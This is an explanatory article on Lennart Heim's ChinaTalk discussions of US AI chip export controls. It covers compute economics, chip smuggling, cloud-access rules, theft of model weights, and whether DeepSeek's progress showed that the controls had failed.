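# Lennart Heim on ChinaTalk: Export Controls, DeepSeek, Huawei and the Compute Gap, 2023 to 2025

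## The appearances and the export rules they discuss

Lennart Heim researches compute, the computing power that AI companies use to build and run their models, and what governments can achieve by controlling access to it. Between February 2023 and August 2025 he appeared repeatedly on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast and newsletter about China and technology. The conversations cover the US attempt to hold back Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Heim broadly supports that policy and spent much of his time on ChinaTalk explaining why its effects would come later, and in different places, than most people expected.

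Heim trained as an electrical engineer. When he first appeared on ChinaTalk, in *AI Compute 101* (Schneider, 2023), he was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he led the work on compute governance, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*. He also worked at Epoch, a group that collects data on trends in machine learning. By his second appearance he had moved to RAND, the US policy research organization. He led compute research in its Technology and Security Policy Center and was a professor at RAND's graduate school, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*. An undated GovAI profile, *Lennart Heim*, lists the same RAND posts and an adjunct fellowship at GovAI.

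Schneider previously worked at the video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, according to the Lawfare page *Jordan Schneider*. The historian Chris Miller, author of the prize-winning semiconductor industry history *Chip War*, co-hosted the first conversation with Heim and took part in all the later ones below.

| Date | Format | With Heim | Subject |
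|---|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2023 | Podcast, with two newsletter transcripts | Schneider, Miller | What compute is, what training costs, who should get access, chip smuggling |
| January 2025, apparently recorded in December 2024 | Podcast and transcript | Schneider, Miller | Reasoning models, theft of AI secrets, data centers in the Middle East, Huawei's use of TSMC |
| January 2025 | Emergency podcast | Schneider, Miller, Jimmy Goodrich, Dylan Patel | The AI Diffusion rule |
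| Late January 2025 | Guest essay | Sihao Huang (co-author) | DeepSeek and the export controls |
| August 13, 2025 | Emergency podcast and transcript | Schneider, Miller | The sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The release set off a public argument about whether the export controls had failed. The conversation in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* already deals with DeepSeek, but it almost certainly predates R1. Schneider speaks of heading into 2025 and asks for holiday reading, and Heim counts the memory controls of December 2024 among "this year's" rules. So Heim was defending the controls against the DeepSeek objection some weeks before it became front-page news. The guest essay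 followed R1's release, which Heim and Huang place in the previous week, and a footnote in congressional testimony by Alperovitch dates RAND's version of the essay to January 28.

The table omits one well-known ChinaTalk episode because Heim was not a guest. In late August 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose processor the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on a 7-nanometer process, and in September ChinaTalk ran an emergency episode about it with the chip analysts Dylan Patel and Doug O'Laughlin. *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023) presents the guests' judgments, not Heim's, including Patel's view that SMIC was already producing a good share of working chips.

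### Training, deployment and the two numbers that describe a chip

Heim's arguments rely on a distinction between two uses of compute. The first is training, the computation that produces a model. A program shows the model an enormous number of examples and gradually adjusts its internal values, called parameters, to improve its outputs. In *AI Compute 101*, Heim gave Schneider the example of a phone's voice assistant. A company trains it in a data center on millions of hours of speech, and the finished product may be small enough to run on the phone.

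Heim and his colleagues had found that the compute used to train leading machine-learning systems doubled every six months over the preceding decade, while chip performance, following Moore's Law, doubled only every two years. Over two years, training compute therefore grew sixteenfold while chip performance only doubled. Developers had to make up the remaining factor of eight, mostly by spending more and running more chips at once. Heim estimated that training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, cost roughly $9 million to $14 million, counting one successful run and excluding earlier experiments.

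Deployment, which engineers also call inference, means running a finished model. Each answer takes far less computation than training, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Length began to matter much more around the end of 2024, because developers had started to release models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The computation this takes is known as test-time compute. Heim explained that if a model that used to reply in one second now takes ten, the chips are unavailable to other users for all ten. Even before such models spread, Heim and Huang wrote, AI companies typically used 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment. The line between training and deployment was also blurring, since companies now use finished models to generate training material for the next ones.

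In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20, Heim reduced a chip's many specifications to two, processing speed and memory bandwidth. Processing speed is measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory, measured in terabytes per second. The task determines which one limits a system's performance.

For example, suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each taking up one byte of memory, and runs on a chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second and reads two terabytes per second. Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion, which this chip finishes in a fifth of a millisecond. But the chip must also fetch all 100 billion parameters from memory for every token, which takes 50 milliseconds. A single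 user therefore gets at most 20 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed, while doubling its FLOP/s would hardly help.

Companies reduce this waste by answering many users together, so that one pass through the parameters serves all of them. That works less well for long answers, because the chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each conversation, and the record grows with every token. The problem mostly doesn't arise in training, because the text is known in advance and the chip can process thousands of tokens for each pass through memory. Processing speed is usually the limit there instead.

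The industry addresses the bottleneck with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. When Heim spoke in August 2025, only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made it in volume. If a government limits only FLOP/s, it mainly hampers training, and chipmakers can still sell slow processors with excellent memory, such as the H20.

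### The rules, in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Key parts of the strategy date from Donald Trump's first term, as Allen (2025) told the Senate, and the Biden administration greatly expanded them. Some rules cover finished AI chips, and others cover what China would need to make its own, above all the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. A separate instrument, the Entity List, names firms that need a license to buy any US technology, including Huawei and SMIC. Heim said in summary that a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC may not make advanced chips for a listed company or AI chips above a set performance for any Chinese customer.

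- **October 2022.** Commerce barred sales to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, along with tools for advanced chipmaking. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of its A100 and H100 and had slower links.
- **October 2023.** Commerce dropped the test for link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Memory bandwidth stayed uncontrolled. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits and introduced it in early 2024.
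- **December 2024.** Commerce banned sales of HBM to China. Heim thought the ban would hurt deployment more than training, though he doubted that the official documents gave this as the reason.
- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group that included Poland and Switzerland faced caps, and China and other adversaries stayed shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.
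- **April 2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. It skipped the normal rulemaking process and used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that a product now needs a license. Heim cited press reports that the letters also set a ceiling on memory bandwidth, 1.4 terabytes per second, far below the H20's.
- **August 2025.** The administration granted Nvidia licenses for the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump said he had opened at 20 percent. The license requirement itself remained in force, so the government could close the door again without writing a new rule.

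The last two entries explain the tone of the August episode, in which Heim called the April ban "a big success" days after the government had begun to undo it. He was open to allowing H20 sales in exchange for a real concession on national security, but he did not count a share of Nvidia's revenue as one.

US policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In June 2026, Bresnick wrote in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's controls on rare earth exports had frightened the administration into a technological détente. The next month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to Congress that Chinese firms had bought some of Nvidia's H200s, a far more powerful chip than the H20. He spoke of "very few shipments" and left open the possibility of more, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). But Commerce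 has also issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced compute, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. When Heim spoke in August 2025, Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced chips over the internet. On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the US could still choose either dealmaking with China or strict enforcement, but that something in between was more likely.

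### How far to trust the transcripts

Most of what Heim argued on ChinaTalk survives as edited conversation, and the editing is uneven. In the test-time compute transcript, Nvidia's response to the 2022 rules appears as "the H800 and H800", where Heim must have meant the A800 and H800. The 2023 text describes AI training as "lots of metrics and applications", which should surely read "matrix multiplications". Such slips are harmless to anyone who knows the subject, but a few others could mislead. The H20 transcript attributes testimony that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 to "Tesla", but the witness was Kessler. In the same transcript, Heim recalls complaints about an "October framework" that put Poland and Switzerland in a second tier, which can only be the Diffusion rule of January.

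Other errors may be Heim's own slips in unscripted speech. In August 2025 he says that OpenAI was using Amazon's Trainium chips, but later in the episode he names Anthropic as the company moving to them, which is more likely to be right. Numbers from the podcasts are best read as orders of magnitude unless a written source confirms them. The DeepSeek essay is more reliable because Heim and Huang wrote it for publication and could check it first.

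The record also has gaps. ChinaTalk put the last 4,000 words of its 2023 newsletter transcript behind a paywall, including Heim's case for compute as the natural bottleneck in AI and his thoughts on cloud providers. Schneider's notes for the Diffusion episode, in *EMERGENCY POD*, list the guests and the question of who may build data centers under the rule, but include none of the discussion. In the DeepSeek essay, Heim and Huang mention the rule only briefly, saying that they expected it to close some loopholes but worried about how well the government would carry it out.

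Miller mostly asked questions and set out the competing positions, but Schneider opposed the H20 sale about as firmly as Heim did. Nobody from Nvidia or the administration took part. Listeners heard the strongest opposing arguments from people who had already rejected them or gave them only limited weight. Heim, for example, agreed only "on the margin" with the technology analyst Ben Thompson's claim that China would be less likely to invade Taiwan if it could keep buying chips made there.

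## Reasoning from what compute is: smuggling, cloud access and stolen models

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute, and in 2023 Schneider asked Heim which of them would be hardest to keep from spreading. In *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Heim reasons that data and algorithms are digital, so anyone who breaks into a company's network can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original. A chip is different because nobody else can use it while it runs one person's program. Hackers could try to train a model secretly in someone else's data center, but Heim thought the owner would notice because the intruder's work would crowd out the owner's own.

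The same is true of cocaine, which governments have never managed to control, so Heim's case also depends on who makes the chips. TSMC makes every A100. Heim said he could probably get cocaine made if he wanted to, but might not manage to build an A100 in his lifetime. A government with influence over TSMC and a few other companies can decide who gets to buy new chips, but has much less control over what happens to them after the first sale.

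When Schneider asked whether China could smuggle in enough compute, Heim first replied that this takes a lot of chips. His 2023 growth figures suggest that the number needed rises quickly. Training compute was outgrowing chip performance eightfold every two years, so to keep up, a smuggler, like any developer, would need eight times as many chips every two years, all from the newest generation. In January 2025 Heim told ChinaTalk that current systems used around 20,000 chips. At the 2023 rate, that would become 160,000 after two years and nearly 1.3 million after four, which fits his remark that future systems may need millions.

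The trend can't go on forever, though. A $10 million training run, about what PaLM cost, would cost $5 billion after six years of such growth and more than $300 billion after ten, or roughly one percent of US GDP. Heim told Schneider he doubted that the country would spend that much on a single model. Once spending levels off, the number of chips a smuggler has to find levels off too. Better algorithms reduce that number, and Heim cited research showing that they had contributed as much as compute to progress in image recognition.

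### Smuggling

Schneider brought up cocaine when discussing chip smuggling. Because Nvidia sold so many chips every year, he thought a state could easily divert some to a server farm in Guizhou. Heim mentioned a woman caught carrying chips into China under a fake baby bump, to show how little one person can carry. Schneider objected that she had been dodging import taxes, which is very different from a state-run operation.

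Miller thought the drug comparison was wrong for another reason. Cocaine ends up with a million different consumers, but smuggled chips would end up in perhaps a hundred data centers, which are large enough for satellites to see. Schneider replied that the trade could go "from narrow to wide to narrow": a chipmaker sells to a hundred distributors, the chips pass through tens of thousands of hands, and then someone gathers them up again. Miller still thought that the small number of final customers made tracking easier, and Heim added his point that the supply chain is concentrated where the chips come from. Since then, most of the trouble has been in the stage Schneider described, as chips change hands between the chipmaker and the final data centers.

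By January 2025 Heim was saying that chip smuggling "still happens" but that large volumes were much harder to get. In August he told ChinaTalk that there was probably "tons of smuggling" of high-bandwidth memory, partly because the South Korean factories are so close to China. He still wanted the ban, because smuggling is slower and more awkward than buying openly, and he hoped better enforcement would reduce the smuggling.

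On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). His description and Heim's, of a concentrated supply chain, can both be true because manufacturing is concentrated, while the resale of finished servers involves many companies in many countries.

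Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that may have diverted chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts its history, largely from New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce barred AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet Alibaba became its main customer, lenders and investors provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers needed no license because the buyer was formally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept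 supplying it.

Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly did anything wrong. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

If the suspicions are right, they count against the idea that the controls work because chips are hard to smuggle in large volumes. Even at $50,000 apiece, $2 billion buys 40,000 chips, twice the number Heim gave for a leading system in January 2025, and none of them had to be hidden in luggage. But the senators could not get Huang to say how many chips went to Megaspeed, and McGuire regards the number that reached China as the most important open question. Until investigators answer it, Heim's claim that smugglers struggle to move large volumes is neither confirmed nor refuted. Miller's point that data centers are visible doesn't settle the matter either,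 because a satellite image doesn't show who supplied the chips or who is using them.

### From an open question to customer checks

In 2023, Heim noted that China might not need to move any chips, because a developer there could train a model on servers in Arizona. He called this "an open question" and did not claim to have a solution. He suggested that cloud companies might need strict customer checks and guessed that enforcing them would take a law. Chinese organizations mostly used their own data centers at the time, for privacy reasons, but Heim expected more of them to want to rent as their A100s fell behind newer chips. Miller pointed out that Alibaba could legally buy controlled chips for its data centers outside China, and Schneider noted that most Chinese firms could freely use server farms in Singapore.

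The gap came from an old legal interpretation. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

By January 2025 Heim had divided the problem into three questions: where the chips are, who is using them, and what they are doing with them. He thought US cloud providers could help answer the second by verifying their customers, as banks do, and had argued for this in the paper *Governing Through the Cloud*. The idea builds on his 2023 statement that companies that provide compute should take responsibility for its use. His example then was Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler. In interviews, Heim asked candidates how they would get around the export controls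 if they were China, and was surprised how few thought of renting compute in the cloud.

The immediate application was in the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted large numbers of AI chips and needed US licenses to buy them. The US government could attach conditions to those licenses. Heim liked the idea of letting Microsoft or another US provider run the data centers, because he considered US companies far more reliable gatekeepers than local ones. Miller said this made some people uncomfortable, since it would leave the US and its allies in charge of other countries' AI infrastructure for a long time. Heim called that a fair criticism, but said he would describe the aim as responsible AI development.

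The Diffusion rule of January 2025 applied similar reasoning worldwide. The government could not watch every user, so it relied on trusted operators and limited how many chips others could accumulate. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, one class of approved companies could build data centers anywhere outside the restricted countries, and a second class could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set the allowances one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

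Location verification, another proposal from this period, would only show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, which would require it, was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In August 2025 Heim complained that people misunderstood the purpose of location verification, which was to confirm that chips sold to Malaysia or Singapore stayed there. He said it would be nearly useless for chips sold openly to China, because the Chinese military could remotely use a chip located at Tencent without the US knowing.

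### Renting as an alternative to selling

In the same August episode Heim suggested that if the US wanted China to have more computing power, it should rent out the chips instead of selling them. Chinese companies could connect to data centers in the US or to the huge one planned in the UAE. American firms would still make money, and the US would keep "more control and more leverage", because it could cut off a customer that turned out to have military links.

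Heim's remark about Tencent makes this harder to believe, though less so when a US company owns the machines. Microsoft knows which account is using its chips and how heavily, and it can close the account. But checking a customer mostly establishes who signed the contract. Tencent could let someone else use its account, or a shell company could sign up. If Nvidia could certify Megaspeed as a cloud provider, a cloud company may not do much better at vetting its own customers.

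US leverage also depends on what the customer uses the chips for. If a Chinese company rents chips to run a chatbot, the US can take the chatbot offline in a day. But if the company rents them to train a model, it can download the finished model and keep it after the lease ends. This follows from Heim's distinction between chips and files.

Renting also does little to address Heim's main objection to the H20 sale, which was how much compute China would gain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60 percent. Heim was right that renting is safer than selling, because the US can cut off access to rented chips later, but that doesn't make it safe to rent China as much compute as it wants.

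A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling the H200 to China. One condition is that the recipient screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. This leaves the checking to the company that holds the chips, which is what worried Heim in the Tencent example.

In November the administration restricted renting itself. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop Chinese users getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's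 speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading training run uses. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule also makes overseas data centers identify their end users. So the government adopted Heim's customer checks but closed off much of the renting he had recommended. Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips located in the US, because the rule is about data centers abroad and Wiley's lawyers say it narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

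Checking the ultimate parent company helps with openly Chinese-owned firms in places like Singapore, but less when the ownership papers name someone else, as Megaspeed's did. Perhaps for that reason, the rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. McGuire points to another gap in the controls, which have not prohibited sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur, was reportedly a main supplier to Megaspeed.

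Congress may still pass the law that Heim thought necessary in 2023. The House has approved the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, but industry groups and foreign governments have resisted it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that whether cloud controls succeed will depend on their scope, technically robust enforcement, and settling what it means to treat a service as an export.

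### Stolen models

In January 2025, Heim took up an awkward consequence of the 2023 argument. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. The file contains the model's weights, the parameter values set during training, and a thief who copies it gets the trained model without owning the chips. Heim said this could reduce or even bypass the need for them. "Bypass" goes too far, because the thief still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to serve millions of users.

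New algorithms also leak. Heim called them "compute multipliers" because they let a developer do more with the same chips, and said that people could pick them up at the right parties in San Francisco. The leading companies had stopped publishing most of their methods about two years earlier, but had not secured them against a determined state. Heim called this "the worst of both worlds", because American researchers could no longer learn from the work while foreign spies could still steal it.

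Schneider worried that strict security at AI labs would do more damage than the theft of their models. The best labs attract people from all over the world, many of them from China, and depend on researchers talking freely. Security clearances would keep some of those people out, and strict compartmentalization would stop the rest from sharing results. He also wasn't sure that any organization could keep its secrets from China indefinitely, since Chinese hackers had recently broken into US phone networks in the operation known as Salt Typhoon.

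Heim agreed that security has downsides and that fully classified research would slow innovation. He wanted to start with easy measures, and to strengthen companies' existing protections against outsiders while leaving people inside free to talk to each other. This addresses Schneider's point about research culture fairly well, at least for the early steps, but Heim didn't really try to answer his point about Salt Typhoon.

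Miller asked whether a stolen algorithm is useful without the experience of the people who developed it. Heim said this kind of know-how protects ASML, whose machines are very hard to copy even from the blueprints, but may protect AI less because the field is so young. It probably protects model weights least, since a finished model already works.

The Diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. A license requirement can restrict where a company sends its own model, but thieves would ignore it. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting.

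## DeepSeek as a test of the export controls

Heim thought DeepSeek's model revealed little about the US export controls, because the company had relied on chips from before the controls had much force. The popular argument by late January 2025 was that the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had built a model about as good as OpenAI's despite US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Heim agreed that the model was good, and he and Huang rejected attempts to dismiss DeepSeek's progress as propaganda.

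### The chips DeepSeek already had

Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and Heim told ChinaTalk that it was "just as effective" as the chips the US had banned. Heim and Huang therefore date the real restrictions to that month. DeepSeek trained V3, the language model it released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. Allen, citing DeepSeek's paper, said in congressional testimony that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at 58 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, not counting the hundreds of experiments before it.

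V3 is therefore decent evidence that the first version of the controls failed, and Heim more or less said so when he complained that the oversight "cost us a year". Allen also saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed, but he rejected the further claim that DeepSeek had shown that huge numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary.

Heim also argued that the controls would start to hurt a company later, when it wanted to replace or expand its data centers. Leading systems at the time took around 20,000 chips, and a company that had stocked up early could still find that many. Heim and Huang wrote that China was still running data centers with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while US companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. If the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train, the old stock would no longer be enough.

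Nobody outside DeepSeek seems to know how big that stock was. On the podcast, Heim mentioned a reported 20,000 A100s, but the essay gives the number as 10,000. The lower number has more support. It appears in the introduction to a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers, and according to CSIS only four other companies in China, all major technology firms, had that many chips.

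Estimates of how many newer chips DeepSeek has vary even more. Heim and Huang cite reports of a cluster of 50,000 H800s. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors, where participants thought the company had perhaps 3,000 and flatly rejected the figure of 50,000. Dylan Patel's best guess was more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips, which include the H100 and H20 as well as the H800, so Heim and Huang's essay may have made a loose estimate more specific.

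This hardly affects the time-lag argument, since even 3,000 H800s were enough to train V3. But it weakens the essay's claim that DeepSeek learned to manage with few chips by first experimenting with many. That claim is plausible if the company had 50,000 H800s, but if it had only 3,000 and some older chips, it seems more likely to have economized because it had to.

### From fewer chips to fewer users

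Heim and Huang thought export controls could rarely stop a particular training run but could hold back a whole industry. When Schneider asked what it means to be short of compute, Heim described a feedback loop. A company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so it learns less about how to build good models. It also serves fewer people, perhaps one million instead of ten million. Fewer users bring in less training data and less revenue, so the company can afford fewer chips for its next model. Heim expected AI research assistants to make this worse, because a company with ten times the compute could run ten times as many of them.

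Most of this loop depends on running models, whereas two years earlier the three of them had thought about AI progress mainly in terms of training. Miller therefore asked whether the reasons for the controls had changed. Heim replied that the new approach supplemented the old one. Larger models also tend to be better at reasoning step by step, so a company that wants good reasoning still has to pay for a big training run.

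The essay estimates that AI companies use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment, so access to chips matters more when models use more test-time compute. Suppose a company uses 7,000 of its 10,000 chips to answer users. If a new reasoning model needs ten times as much computation per answer, those 7,000 chips can handle only a tenth as many questions, and the company needs another 63,000 to keep serving the same users. The shortage eventually affects training too, because finished models write some of the training material.

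The 60 to 80 percent estimate may not apply to a company like DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The two estimates may describe different kinds of company, since a firm with a mass-market product has to answer far more users' questions than a research lab. If so, a chip shortage would hurt DeepSeek mainly by limiting its research. Heim's loop includes that effect, but he and Huang put more emphasis on deployment.

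Miller also wondered whether the new emphasis weakened the security case. A government can say it doesn't want a rival to train a particular dangerous system, but limiting how much AI a country can run for any purpose starts to look like an attempt to hold down its productivity. Heim answered that it depends, and admitted that it is hard to build a security argument around specific capabilities when each of them keeps getting cheaper. The essay suggests that the answer varies with the use. A compute shortage could hinder mass surveillance, which takes a great deal of compute, but would do little to stop a single user.

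### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Heim and Huang were not surprised that V3 took so little compute, because better algorithms have always reduced the amount needed to reach a given level of performance. They distinguish an access effect, in which smaller developers can now reach that level, from a performance effect, in which larger developers can use the same improvement to build something better.

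For example, suppose training a model to a certain level of ability takes 20,000 chips running for two months, and a new algorithm cuts the number of chips needed tenfold. A company with 2,000 chips can now reach that level. But a company with 200,000 chips can use the same algorithm to train a model that would previously have taken two million, and it still has a hundred times as much compute as the smaller company. This is why Heim and Huang thought Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 B200s.

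The example assumes that the larger company can use the smaller one's methods. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can try them. But participants in the Chinese meeting warned that a technique that saves compute on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where keeping the whole cluster stable matters more. The performance effect also matters only if the extra performance is useful. If last year's model is already good enough for a military task, a rival that reaches last year's level has what it needs. Heim and Huang accepted that capabilities would spread whatever the US did, but argued that controls delay the spread.

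### Cheap rentals and patient investors

Miller brought up two facts that didn't fit with China being short of chips. Renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper there than in the US, which suggested either that China had enough of them or that few people wanted them. And ByteDance was the only big Chinese technology company steadily raising its investment in AI infrastructure as the American ones were. Miller suggested that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu doubted the demand, worried about a chatbot saying something sensitive about Xi Jinping, or remembered the government's recent crackdown on their industry.

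Heim pointed out that China has much less venture capital for risky bets such as billion-dollar data centers. This helps explain the low investment but not the low prices for renting chips. A few weeks later, in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, Schneider spoke of a "weird chip surplus" in China, with local governments holding some of the chips. Scattered chips are not much use for a large training run, so such a surplus can exist alongside a shortage of big clusters. But they can run models for users, and it is hard to see how a chip shortage could have been the main limit on Chinese AI services when chips were cheap to rent. Weak demand is the simpler explanation for that period, and it fits the view that the controls had not yet had much effect.

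Heim himself raised another objection, that the Chinese government can subsidize companies that earn little, so a company with few users may still be able to pay for its next model. DeepSeek had a similar advantage from private funding. It relied entirely on Liang's own wealth until 2026, according to The Information (2026). Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek's first outside funding round then raised $7 billion from investors including Tencent and a state AI fund. Money from investors or the state can replace revenue in Heim's loop, but not the data that users provide, and it can buy chips only if somebody is able to sell them.

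### Liang's fourfold gap

According to the essay, the controls "haven't yet had time to bite" and "already impact Chinese AI development". These can both be true if the first is about training individual models and the second is about costs and deployment. But a defender of the controls can then dismiss any Chinese success as too early to count, while treating any difficulty as proof that the policy works. So it matters how good the evidence was that the controls were already hurting Chinese AI development.

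Heim and Huang's main evidence was a quotation from Liang. They wrote that DeepSeek's leadership had acknowledged "a 4x compute disadvantage" despite its efficiency gains. In the original interview, Liang compares the best Chinese work with the best foreign work. He estimates that Chinese developers need twice the computing power for the same result because their model designs and training methods are worse, and twice as much again because they get less out of their data, for a total of four times as much. The Chinese text of the interview, from 暗涌, has the same calculation.

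Liang's figure therefore measures inefficiency, not the number of chips a developer has. If an American developer could train a model with 1,000 chips, a Chinese one would need 4,000. A shortage of chips would widen the gap further. A developer with half as many chips as its rival and a fourfold inefficiency would have an eighth of the rival's effective compute. Liang didn't blame the inefficiency on export controls. He said, months before DeepSeek released V3, that the company was working to close the gap.

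The essay also quotes better evidence from the same interview. Asked about fundraising, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. So by mid-2024 the controls were at least a nuisance to DeepSeek, whose success people would soon cite as an argument against them.

### What would have proved Heim wrong

Heim gave no date by which the controls should have had their effect, which makes the time-lag argument hard to refute. But his claim that Chinese companies would struggle to upgrade and expand would be wrong if they went for years without Nvidia's newer chips and still trained models on the American scale and served them to as many people. He also said the controls would become ineffective if compute stopped being the main thing that determines what a model can do. A strong Chinese model trained on smuggled or rented chips would be weaker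 evidence about the time lag, because it would mainly show that the controls had not kept the chips from its developer.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on April 24, 2026, and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek also used Ascend chips for some of the training. But no public evidence shows that it used them for pre-training, the initial stage that takes the most computation, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a large model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this plausible, but the model performs worse than the leading models.

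Deployment has gone better for DeepSeek than Heim and Huang expected. They predicted that it would have trouble with surges in use, but Huawei has since allocated it about 16,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4, against demand of 3 to 10 trillion from paying customers. If they ran only the larger version, they would process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, which might not be enough. DeepSeek has also never tried very hard to win users. Liang told investors that it had considered closing its consumer products, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

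That remark comes from a transcript that leaked on July 23 of an investor meeting in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. But Fan and Li report that DeepSeek paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments, which makes the transcript more likely to be real.

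If so, it is the best evidence yet for the time lag. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. Before that, it must have had fewer than 10,000. An A100 has about a third of an H100's processing speed, so the Chinese insiders' count of 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s is equivalent to a little over 6,000 H-series chips. That count is consistent with Yicai's report, but the 50,000 H800s in Heim and Huang's essay are not. DeepSeek apparently relied on its old stock for years, and only in spring 2026 did it reach the scale that Heim had given for a leading system more than a year earlier.

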